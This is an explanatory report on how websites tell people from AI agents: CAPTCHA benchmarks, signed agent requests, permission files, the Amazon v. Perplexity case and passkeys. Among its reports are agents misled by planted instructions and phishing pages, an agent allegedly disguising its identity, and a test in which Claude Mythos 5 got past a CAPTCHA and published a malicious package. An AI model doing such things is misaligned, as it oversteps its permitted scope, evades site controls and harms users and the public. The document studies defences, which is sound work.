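An agent that recognises scams well can spare its user many losses, including some from scams that a list of known phishing sites would miss. But the model judges what is a scam from material the scammer controls, so its recognition doesn't meet the condition that no text can switch the protection off. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found in *AgentPhishing* that agents which handled older phishing emails safely often failed on emails adapted to agents.

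Roy and colleagues propose using software outside the agent's reasoning to check for personal data in whatever the agent is about to submit, whether or not the agent has expressed suspicion. Such a check could stop a social security number from going to an unknown site. A passkey protects logins in a similar way, because it won't work on an imitation site even if neither the agent nor the user notices that the site is fake.

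Payments are harder to protect this way. Code can verify that the money goes to the shop the agent chose and stays within the user's limit, but a dishonest shop can satisfy both conditions and never send the laptop. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the important terms of a transaction before the final action. This would catch a hidden subscription or surprise fee if the site discloses it, and if not, a spending limit can at least cap the loss.

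## Can a website still tell a person from a program?

Many websites use CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, but agents now solve so many of the common types that a correct answer is no longer good evidence of a person. In a benchmark published in June 2026, the best agent solved 90 per cent of the puzzles on an uncluttered page. Newer puzzles, and checks on how the visitor clicks and drags, stopped most attempts by models from early 2026. But a shop that wants to serve customers' agents and block spammers' agents can't use either method to tell them apart.

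### From hard problems to hidden scores

Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford set out the original idea in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). A website should give visitors a problem that people find easy and that AI researchers haven't yet solved. A program that passed reliably would then be an advance in AI as well as a break in the defence. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, write this as the overlap between two sets of problems:

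*H-Easy* ∩ *AI-Hard*

A CAPTCHA relies on problems that are easy for humans but hard for AI, and progress in AI keeps leaving fewer of them. Programs learned to read distorted text and then to pick out objects in photographs. Each time, CAPTCHA makers moved on to something harder, such as rotating an object to match another.

Xu and colleagues report that Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile then replaced puzzles with risk scores based on signals about the visitor's browser and behaviour.

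Risk scores can mislead in both directions when an agent is browsing. An agent in the user's own browser uses the user's device, cookies and logins, so many of the signals match a real customer even if that customer is not at the computer. An agent on a company's server uses an unfamiliar browser with no history, so it may get a poor score even when it is doing an ordinary task.

There is little independent evidence on how well the scores work. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible systems, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, and found that they differed significantly in how well they detected agents, but Roundtable sells one of the five. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. Published totals of automated traffic therefore probably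 miss many agents in ordinary browsers.

Scores and puzzles burden people in different ways. According to the United Nations University (UNU), reCAPTCHA collects data including a visitor's browsing history. A puzzle on its own needs less personal data, but it drives real visitors away. UNU cites a sign-up form whose completion rate rose from 48 to 64 per cent after invisible spam detection replaced its CAPTCHA.

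### How many puzzles agents solve

Earlier CAPTCHA-breaking programs were usually trained for one type of puzzle, so a website could defend itself by switching to another. Halligan, a 2025 solver built on a general model that handles both images and text, weakened that defence. It was tested on 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, cite it as evidence that general models can solve types they were never trained on.

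Open CaptchaWorld, another 2025 benchmark, tested agents on 20 types of puzzle in a browser. In early 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues) reported results on similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked for a particular animal. Leading models also solved 80 to 90 per cent of those that required swapping two squares of a grid to complete a row.

A CAPTCHA benchmark can be misleading if its puzzles are rare on real websites. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 categories, and weighted each category by how often a simulated visitor following links would meet it. A small model trained for the task had a weighted pass rate 9.4 per cent higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large commercial models they tested.

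Two later benchmarks also had agents work on live pages. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. The table shows their results alongside those for the new puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed to defeat agents.

| Benchmark | Test | Best general-purpose model | People |
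|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February | 27 new types | 5.9% | 98.8% |
| Song and colleagues, June | Ten types; only the answer counts | 90.0% | Not in the main results |
| Song and colleagues, June | Eight of those types; the actions count too | 45.0% | Not in the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues, September | 20 types | 69.2% | 94.1% |

The rows shouldn't be read as a trend, because the puzzles and models differ. Zhang and colleagues' human score comes from only two people. The newest models tested on these benchmarks, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, already have successors that may do better.

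In a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the site's CAPTCHA stumped it. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same images and doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired. But the CAPTCHA only delayed the model, which Anthropic reports eventually registered an account and published a malicious package.

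### Why seeing the answer isn't enough

Besides recognising the right picture, an agent on a live page has to find the puzzle, turn its answer into a click or drag at the right point, keep track of what has changed, and submit.

Agents can fail at any of these steps. Song and colleagues found that weaker models misread the text or pictures, mid-range models often identified the target but clicked in the wrong place, and the strongest mainly failed on puzzles that needed several actions in order. Adding irrelevant content around the puzzle lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model, from 90.0 to 79.2 per cent, but barely affected GPT-5.4.

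Zhang and colleagues found an even simpler failure in a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which often worked on a puzzle without ever submitting an answer. It averaged 56.6 per cent on the four types of puzzle that submit automatically, but never scored above 0.5 per cent on any of the other 16, where it had to press a button to submit.

An agent's score on a CAPTCHA test also depends partly on the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues report that every agent using the Browser Use framework scored zero on six of MirrorCAPTCHA's 18 categories. They say the framework can't perform some of the fine movements that certain puzzles need. Another framework could raise a low score without any change to the model.

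Song and colleagues' stricter test suggests that a website might stop more agents by checking their actions as well as their answers. The page recorded whether the agent had dragged the piece or clicked on the target, and whether each change followed the puzzle's rules. On the eight puzzle types that supported this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0 to 23.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3 to 45.0 per cent. On slider puzzles alone, Opus's score fell from 98.25 to 10 per cent.

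These drops don't show how well such a check separates agents from people, because the main results include no human score. A person who uses a keyboard or assistive software instead of a mouse might also produce unusual movements and be locked out. The researchers' check is also simpler than commercial bot detection and isn't meant to reproduce it.

Clumsy actions may not be a lasting weakness either. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles of the same 20 types, its score rose from 11.4 to 71.7 per cent, slightly above that of the best commercial model they tested. It still scored well below humans, but a few puzzle types accounted for most of the gap.

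### New puzzles and how long they last

Liu and colleagues argue that CAPTCHA makers should stop making old puzzles harder and instead look for tasks where people and agents differ most. Their 27 puzzle types include judging reflections, following motion across several frames and assembling a jigsaw. Software generates most of the puzzles along with their answers, so a website would not run out of them.

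People solved 98.8 per cent and took an average of 31 seconds. The best agent, running GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 per cent. Giving models more time to reason helped only slightly, with Gemini 3 Flash rising from 0.6 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2 per cent at its highest. In one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right area but pressed the submit button without dragging anything.

Part of this gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash failed more than 70 per cent of a pilot set and people passed more than 90 per cent. This made low scores likely for that model, though other companies' models did badly too. The main tests used the Browser Use framework, which may also have lowered the scores. When Claude Opus 4.5 was run in three frameworks on a smaller set, it solved between 0 and 4.44 per cent, depending on the framework, so a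 better framework helped but left most of the gap. Some types may not stay hard for models for long, since Opus 4.5 had already solved 60 per cent of one kind of jigsaw in the main tests.

A low pass rate is also less protective than it looks if the visitor can keep trying. If an agent passes a fraction *p* of puzzles and each attempt draws a fresh one at random, its chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is

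1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At a success rate of 5.9 per cent per attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 17 per cent after three attempts and 70 per cent after 20. A website using these puzzles would therefore need to limit retries, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

They also argue that the cost would deter attackers. Testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, and its scores on individual puzzle types are consistent with eight passes in 135 puzzles, or about $390 per pass. But testing Gemini 3 Flash cost only $6.50, or about 40 cents per pass at its 3.2 per cent pass rate on the full set of 519 puzzles. The cost argument is therefore weak against an attacker who can use a cheap model and retry freely.

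CAPTCHA companies can change their puzzles after a benchmark is published, so its results may no longer apply. hCaptcha (2026) says it quickly discards or updates any challenge that programs begin to solve more often. In a February post on its own site, it also claims that total attack volume regularly falls by 70 to 90 per cent on websites that adopt its enterprise product. hCaptcha has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no pass rate for agents. Attackers may also have moved to easier targets, which would reduce attacks on hCaptcha's customers even if agents could solve its puzzles.

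### A customer's agent and a spammer's agent

Suppose an online laptop shop had a CAPTCHA that every person passed and every program failed. It would block an AI agent sent by a customer who was ready to buy. It would also admit workers at a CAPTCHA farm, a business that pays people to solve puzzles for spammers. If the customer's agent handed the puzzle to the customer, the shop would correctly detect a person but then go on serving the agent.

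CAPTCHAs made sense as a filter when nearly all automated visitors were unwelcome. A shop needs to know whether a visitor will buy something, scrape the catalogue or create fake accounts, which is only loosely related to whether the visitor is human. Kumar and colleagues reject blocking agents altogether because many act for real users.

Ordinary CAPTCHAs may even stop more customers' agents than spammers' programs. A spammer's program needs to do little except pass them, and both Zhang and colleagues and the MirrorCAPTCHA researchers found that a small model trained for the purpose could beat large general ones. A customer's agent uses a general model and may also have been told not to solve CAPTCHAs.

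hCaptcha leaves the choice to its customers, who can block, challenge or restrict agents on different parts of a site. This works only if the site can tell that a visitor is an agent. hCaptcha complains that some companies' agents try to avoid detection with the same methods as criminals. It cites the cease-and-desist letters that Amazon sent Perplexity over its Comet browser, and says it has detected fraud campaigns that probably use Comet. It wants legitimate agents to identify themselves, which signed agent identities would make possible, but several other proposals would replace proof of humanity with proof of something else.

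### Making each visit cost something

A website can require each visitor's computer to do some computation. If one visit takes *c* units of computation, then *n* visits take *nc*, which is trivial for a customer making one visit but a heavy load for a scraper making a million requests. The older form, proof of work, makes the visitor's computer search for a number that satisfies a mathematical condition. Kumar and colleagues object that attackers with powerful graphics chips or networks of hijacked computers can do this easily.

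The proposed alternative, the reasoning gate, targets the language model itself. The agent receives a list of clues from different subjects, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. Finding the word makes the model generate a lot of text, which costs money, while the website only compares one word with the stored answer. Solving the gates cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them.

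An agent running in Browser Use solved all the gates on a test website in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some. Reasoning gates would therefore lock out many people who browse for themselves. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting users skip the gate by logging in or being verified by their device, but this gives up some of the anonymity that a puzzle allows. The gates also raise costs for harmless agents and use energy for no other purpose, and a well-funded scraper can pay to get through.

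### Anonymous tokens from a device

An anonymous device token lets a trusted party vouch for the visitor's phone or computer without telling the website who owns it. Privacy Pass, an internet standard published in 2024, supports this arrangement, and Apple uses a version called Private Access Tokens. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The website asks the browser for a token.
2. The device proves to an attester, such as its manufacturer, that it is genuine.
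3. An issuer that trusts the attester signs a token. With a method called a blind signature, the issuer never sees the finished token, so it can't recognise it later.
4. The browser gives the token to the website, which checks the signature.

The signature check still holds when an agent is the operator, because no text on a page can make the website accept a forged signature. But the check proves only that a suitable device took part. An agent running on the user's laptop can use the laptop's tokens while nobody is there, and one on a remote server may have no tokens even if its user is a regular customer.

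The privacy protection depends on the attester, issuer and website keeping their records separate. If they shared them, they might be able to link a visit to a device by its timing. People with old devices or unusual software may not get tokens, and device makers gain influence over who can use the web easily. Kumar and colleagues add that fake accounts and hijacked devices can still overwhelm a website even when each has valid credentials. Issuers can limit the number of tokens per device, but an attacker can obtain more devices.

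### One credential per person

Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to stop one person from posing as thousands. An issuer checks that somebody is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by examining an identity document or, as the company World does, scanning an iris. The person then keeps a secret on their device. A website can use a cryptographic proof to verify that the secret belongs to an enrolled person without learning which one.

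To prevent duplicate accounts, the device can derive a separate pseudonym for each website:

*pseudonym* = *f*(*secret*, *website*)

A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given shop, so the shop can limit them to one account or one discount. They get a different pseudonym at another shop, and if *f* is a suitable one-way function, the two shops can't tell that the pseudonyms belong to the same person.

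This kind of credential suits agents better than a CAPTCHA because it limits scale without requiring the person to be present. A customer could let an agent use their credential, but a spammer with one credential could still open only one account. The limit weakens if people sell, lend or steal credentials.

Enrolment is the main privacy risk, since an issuer that collects iris data or identity documents can lose or misuse them even if the later proofs are anonymous. It also excludes people who lack documents, can't use the scanner or don't trust the issuer. If many websites required a credential, losing it could shut a person out of much of the web.

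### Tests that admit only agents

A few developers have reversed the CAPTCHA to let agents in and keep people out. According to daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot*, the company Browser Use gives free access to agents that solve a maths problem written in scrambled text, which a model can read easily but a person would find impractical to decipher.

Xu and colleagues object that ordinary scripts can pass many tests of this kind, so passing shows only that the visitor is automated. Their test, aCAPTCHA, is meant to separate agents from both people and simple programs. The visitor reads three technical passages in turn and answers a question about each within 15 seconds. A script can't understand the passages, and a language model without an agent's tools can't send the answers. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least about 148 seconds for a passage of average length, which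 is too slow to pass.

Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, attempted 20 sessions and had a median response time of 7.1 seconds. It stayed within the time limit in 18 of them, but this is not its pass rate, because some sessions ended early on wrong answers. The researchers recorded 47 rounds out of a possible 60. Each session can have missed at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions ended before the third passage. The human times come from a model of reading and typing speeds, not from tests on people.

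aCAPTCHA needs no account or identity document, so it asks for little personal data. It excludes people by design, which is acceptable only on a service meant for agents or one with another entrance for humans. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reject legitimate agents with smaller models or slow connections. And a person could get in by giving the passages to an agent. For the laptop shop, the larger drawback is that a spammer's agent can pass as easily as a customer's.

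## How can a website recognise an agent and set rules for it?

A website can reliably recognise an agent only if the company that runs the agent chooses to identify it. Signed requests make that identification hard to fake, and sites could use a proposed rules file to list what they allow agents to do. Neither helps much with an agent that doesn't identify itself. Amazon has been suing Perplexity over such an agent since November 2025.

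### Why the site sees only the customer

An agent in the user's browser sends the user's cookies from the user's IP address. It can also keep the browser's usual user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the browser.

According to the US appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.

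The site's logs therefore record everything as the customer's action. If a customer disputes an order for ten laptops, the shop's log shows the same account, address and browser whether the customer clicked "buy", the agent misunderstood the request, or a planted instruction misled the agent. The shop has no records that would help distinguish these cases, though the agent's operator may.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, have a similar problem. Sites usually count requests by account or internet address. If ten thousand customers run the same company's agent at home, each may stay within the limit, and the site has no way to add up their requests. If the agents run on the company's servers instead, many of them share a few addresses, so a limit meant for one heavy visitor could shut out thousands of customers.

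Terms of service bind the customer who accepted them, but a site can't enforce a ban on agents if it can't tell when one is acting. The user-agent string would identify agents if they all put their names in it, but software can send any text there. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's Comet browser disguises itself as Google Chrome. Amazon at first identified and blocked Comet's agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

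### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for agents to prove who operates them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it from an existing standard for signing web requests. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
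2. For each request, the operator's software prepares a short message containing the name of the site, the time of signing, an expiry time and a reference to the key. It signs this message with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature and the address where the site can find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
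5. The site applies its own rule for that operator, such as admitting its agents, limiting them or turning them away.

If *m* is the message, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*private key*, *m*)

and the site accepts it only if Verify(*public key*, *m*, *s*) succeeds before the expiry time. Because *m* includes the site's name, a dishonest shop that receives a signed request can't reuse the signature at a bank.

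| What the shop wants to know | Ordinary request from the user's browser | Request with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Is an agent involved? | Unknown | Yes |
| Who operates it? | Unknown | The holder of the published key |
| Which customer is it for? | The logged-in account, if any | The logged-in account, if any |
| Did the customer want this action? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has a web page misled the agent? | Unknown | Unknown |

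As with device tokens, no text on a page can forge a signature. But if an agent obeys a planted instruction, its signature on the resulting order will still be valid. A signature also doesn't show that the operator is honest, because a spammer can publish a key too. Sites still need to decide which operators to trust.

When a website trusts an agent's operator, signatures fix some of the problems with logs and rate limits. The shop can record that an agent placed the order for ten laptops and set one limit for all of a company's agents. It would still need other evidence to decide whether the customer or the operator should pay for a mistake.

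Signing is easiest for agents that run on the operator's own servers, because the private key never has to leave them. If an operator put the same private key in every copy of a browser, somebody could extract it and impersonate the operator's agents. The operator could instead have its servers sign each request, but it would then learn every site the agent visits. For a product like Comet, which already sends screenshots to its operator, that would reveal little more.

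The IETF working group began in 2025, and its documents were still drafts at the end of that year, but some companies adopted the method anyway. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, introduced a list of recognised signed agents that included ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Amazon's cloud business began offering signed requests in its browser tool for agents the same year, while Amazon's shop was complaining that Comet did not identify itself.

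A shared list saves each site from investigating operators itself. It also gives the company that keeps the list considerable influence over which new agents can use the web.

### A file of rules for agents

A site that knows who operates an agent still needs a way to tell the agent what it permits. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json` for this purpose. It resembles robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines and other crawlers which pages to avoid. The new file covers what an agent may do on a page, such as clicking a button or submitting a form.

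A laptop shop's file might contain these rules, with the required details about the file itself left out:

```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#buy",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    },
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#review",
      "allowed": false
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
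    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Fill baskets to reserve stock."
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule lets an agent click the "buy" button if a person confirms, and the second forbids it from submitting a product review. The last entry is a guideline in ordinary language, for conduct that the shop can't tie to one button or form. Rules can also set limits, such as ten clicks on a "post" button per hour, and the file can direct agents to a programming interface that does the same job as the web page, much as WebMCP lets a page offer tools.

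The software around the model can enforce the rules about buttons and forms by checking the file before each click and blocking the click if the site forbids it. Marro and colleagues built a Python library to support this and a tool that writes the file from a site owner's instructions. Text on a page can't override the check, but whoever runs the agent can switch it off. The file also gives the site no way to verify that a person confirmed a purchase.

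Guidelines in ordinary language are weaker still, because the model has to interpret them. A malicious site could use them for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is voluntary. They say the file is meant for agents that are willing to follow a site's rules but can't do so now because sites have no standard way to state them. If those agents complied, sites could concentrate on blocking the rest instead of blocking all agents. Major search engines have consistently followed robots.txt, although many scrapers ignore it because they aim to collect as much data as possible.

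This reply is convincing where an agent's developer doesn't know what a site wants, but less so where the developer knows and disagrees. According to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, Amazon had used robots.txt to restrict several AI companies' bots, including Perplexity's, by August 2025. Before Comet's release, Amazon had also told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's shop, so a clearer robots.txt file would not have settled the disagreement.

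### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, after Comet's agent began using Amazon's shop. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass is still unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Under the federal law, Amazon has to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

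On 9 March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's agent from buying on Amazon while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that an agent may break the law on a site that prohibits agents, even if the user has allowed it in. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order before it took effect.

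On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Smith, writing for the three judges, reasoned in these steps:

- The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company. Comet's agent is a tool, so it can't be the one responsible.
- To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but on the evidence so far they never entered Amazon's computers.
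- The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the agent's help.

The court also applied the rule that judges should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading of the law, customers might face criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon had relied on an earlier case involving Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media contacts and, with its users' consent, caused messages to go out on Facebook. The same appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Smith found that case an imperfect guide because the judges had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. Perplexity cited a case about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. Smith found that comparison imperfect too, because Comet's agent appears to do more than collect data.

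The court treated the customer as the one entering the account, so it did not decide whether a customer can authorise someone else, including an agent, to enter against the site's wishes. That question could arise again when an agent runs in a remote browser, because the operator's computers do contact the site in that case. Smith expressly left open cases in which Perplexity controls the agent so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers, as well as the question of liability outside hacking law.

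Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of judges (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence about Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling covered only the facts then before the court, so new evidence about those servers could lead to a different ruling on access.

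The amended complaint relies on contract law. The appeals court had noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon took the same approach when it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September. It told Muse users that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Relying on contract avoids the question of who accesses the computer, but it may leave a shop awkwardly accusing its own customers of breaking their agreement.

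### Control of the shop and choice of software

Constantin quotes Amazon's view that an app offering to buy from another business should identify itself and respect that business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use those details from secure storage without seeing them.

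Shops can also lose advertising revenue when agents visit in place of people, because an advertiser gains little from a placement in search results that only software sees. Amazon adds that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and may not choose the best price or delivery option. Marro and colleagues accept that even well-behaved agents can reduce the income of sites funded by advertising, and they don't expect many such sites to welcome agents through a permissions file. They list online shops among the sites likely to benefit, but a shop that also sells advertising has reasons both to admit agents and to keep them out.

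Perplexity compares Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout. People have long chosen their own browsers, normally without needing a shop's approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the court that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

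Perplexity also argues that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does compete in AI shopping, as it offers a chatbot called Rufus and has tested a "Buy For Me" feature that purchases products from other companies' websites. A competitive motive wouldn't make Amazon's security concerns false, but the appeals court found its evidence for them limited. Amazon's expert described only one risk involving a shopping site, and it concerned a site other than Amazon.

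Requiring agents to identify themselves is easier to defend than giving sites a right to exclude them. A shop that knows an agent placed an order can investigate fraud and settle disputes more fairly, and the customer loses little by disclosing it. But a site that can recognise an agent can also block it, and the string that Amazon wanted Comet to send would have let Amazon block Comet. Operators who expect a ban therefore have little reason to sign their requests, unless a law or an agreement with the site protects agents that do.

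## Do passwords, codes and passkeys still prove that the account holder is present?

A successful login still shows that whoever is using the browser has the customer's credentials, but it shows that the customer is present only if some step took place on a device the agent can't operate. Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, writes that the internet's trust systems assume "a human is at the keyboard". Even when that assumption is false, passkeys still protect against imitation sites, because they don't work there.

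### What each factor was meant to prove

A password proves that whoever enters it knows it. Password checks are built on the assumption that only the account holder does, so an agent that has the password passes the check as easily as its user.

A one-time code is meant to prove control of a particular phone or mailbox. The site sends a random number by a second route and waits for it to come back through the browser. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, require at least six digits and allow each code to work only once, within ten minutes. An authenticator app instead calculates the code from a stored key and, usually, the time:

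*code* = *f*(*key*, *time*)

The site does the same calculation and compares the results.

NIST treats the channel that delivers a code to a device as separate from the login channel, even if both end on the same device, provided that no information passes between them without the user's participation. An agent that can read the user's messages and type into the browser breaks that condition, because it can copy the code across without the user.

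A push approval, in which the user approves a login request sent to their phone, is meant to prove a deliberate decision. In one version, the user was supposed to check that a number on the phone matched one in the browser before approving. NIST no longer accepts this version, because people approve without comparing the numbers, and attackers have sent repeated requests until somebody approved one to make them stop. The user now has to transfer the number from one device to the other, which gives more assurance that they are taking part in the login. But an agent that can see one screen and type on the other can also transfer the number.

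A passkey is meant to prove possession of a device, used at the right site.

### How a passkey login works

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys. It calls whatever holds the passkey an authenticator, which may be a phone, a USB security key or software on a laptop. When a customer registers with a shop, the authenticator creates a pair of matching keys. It gives the public key to the shop and stores the private key with the shop's domain, known as the relying party identifier or RP ID. A later login works as follows:

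1. The shop's server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks that the page may use the RP ID it asks for, which must be the page's own domain or a parent of it.
3. The browser combines the challenge with the page's origin, then sends a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the result to the authenticator, along with the RP ID.
4. The authenticator finds a passkey with exactly that RP ID and asks the user for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
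5. The authenticator signs the hash together with data of its own, including flags that record what the user did.
6. The server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks the challenge, the origin and the flags.

If *C* is the data from the browser and *A* is the data from the authenticator, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*private key*, *A* ∥ *H*(*C*))

where *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. *C* contains the challenge and the origin. *A* contains a hash of the RP ID, the flags and a counter. Because each login has a new challenge, nobody can record a signature and use it again. On authenticators that support the counter, it goes up with each login, so a number that fails to rise may mean that somebody has copied the key.

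### Why a passkey protects an agent from imitation sites

Suppose the passkey's RP ID is `laptops.example`. An agent opens four login pages, and each asks for that passkey.

| Login page | Result |
|---|---|
| `https://www.laptops.example` | Browser allows it |
| `https://login.laptops.example:8443` | Browser allows it |
| `https://laptops.example.deals.test` | Browser refuses |
| `https://laptops-example.shop` | Browser refuses |

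The rule is looser than the same-origin policy because it ignores the port and lets related subdomains share a passkey. A company with several domains can also publish a list of those that may use the same passkey. An imitator can't add its own domain to the list, because the browser fetches the list from the real domain. If the imitation page requests a passkey for its own domain, the authenticator won't have one.

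A draft NIST definition, quoted in FIDO Alliance's *NIST on phishing resistance*, requires a phishing-resistant login to protect its secrets "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". The user doesn't have to notice a wrong web address, so the protection works equally well for an agent, and text on a page can't switch it off. Passwords lack this protection, and as a result models in 1Password's tests typed them into a fake login page. One-time codes lack it too, and NIST says explicitly that they are not phishing-resistant.

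The protection covers only the passkey. An imitation site can ask for a password instead, and if the real site still accepts passwords, the thief can log in with it. A passkey also doesn't protect against text planted on the shop's real pages that misleads the agent after login.

### What the presence flag records

The authenticator's signed data has separate flags for user presence and user verification. W3C defines a presence test as a simple interaction, typically a touch, and verification as a check, such as a PIN or fingerprint, that is meant to distinguish one user from another. A site can require verification, prefer it or discourage it. If the site only prefers it, a login without it still succeeds.

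Neither flag identifies a person. Verification on two occasions indicates that the same user was present both times, but the standard treats people who share an authenticator as one user. If both members of a couple have enrolled their fingerprints on a tablet, the shop can't tell them apart.

How much the flags prove depends on the authenticator. A USB key with a touch sensor requires a physical touch, which an agent can't provide. But W3C also allows software-only authenticators, whose keys may even be on a server. If such an authenticator accepts a click in a window as a presence test, an agent that controls the whole desktop could supply the click, much as it can supply user activation. Someone could also write an authenticator for agents that sets both flags when no person is present.

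The standard lets a site request attestation, a signed statement of what kind of authenticator created the passkey, and reject kinds it doesn't trust. W3C also tells sites not to count user verification as a login factor the first time a passkey reports it, because the site has no reason yet to trust that authenticator's check. A site that accepts any authenticator has only the authenticator's own report that it verified the user.

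Many passkeys sync between devices, so a valid signature may not prove possession of a particular device. It may come from any device that has a copy, including the laptop where the agent runs. The site can check a flag to see whether a passkey can be copied this way.

Intent is even harder to prove, because an authenticator can detect only the user's gesture. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt. A person who touches a security key because an agent asked them to is present but may not know what they approved.

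No published study appears to measure how often agents can complete a passkey login unaided. Most of the eight products that Ukani and colleagues tested couldn't even operate the browser's prompt for creating a passkey.

### Starting inside an open session

Websites normally check a login once, then give the browser a session cookie that identifies the account on later requests. An agent that starts in that browser is already logged in. If the customer logged in with a fingerprint on Monday and a laptop is ordered in the same session on Thursday, the fingerprint is no evidence of who ordered it.

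Whether this happens depends on which browser profile the agent uses, since each profile stores its own cookies, history and passwords. Ukani and colleagues found that some agents use the user's main profile, and Comet is meant to replace the default browser. Browser Use opens the user's installed copy of Chrome with a separate profile, so it doesn't load their history or saved passwords. With a separate profile, the login page appears again until the user logs the agent in.

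A shop can ask for the passkey again before an expensive order. W3C describes a passkey's signature as evidence of consent to a specific transaction, such as logging in or completing a purchase. The extra check would stop an agent that had a session cookie but couldn't operate the authenticator, though it wouldn't show that the person had read the order.

### When the agent can read the code

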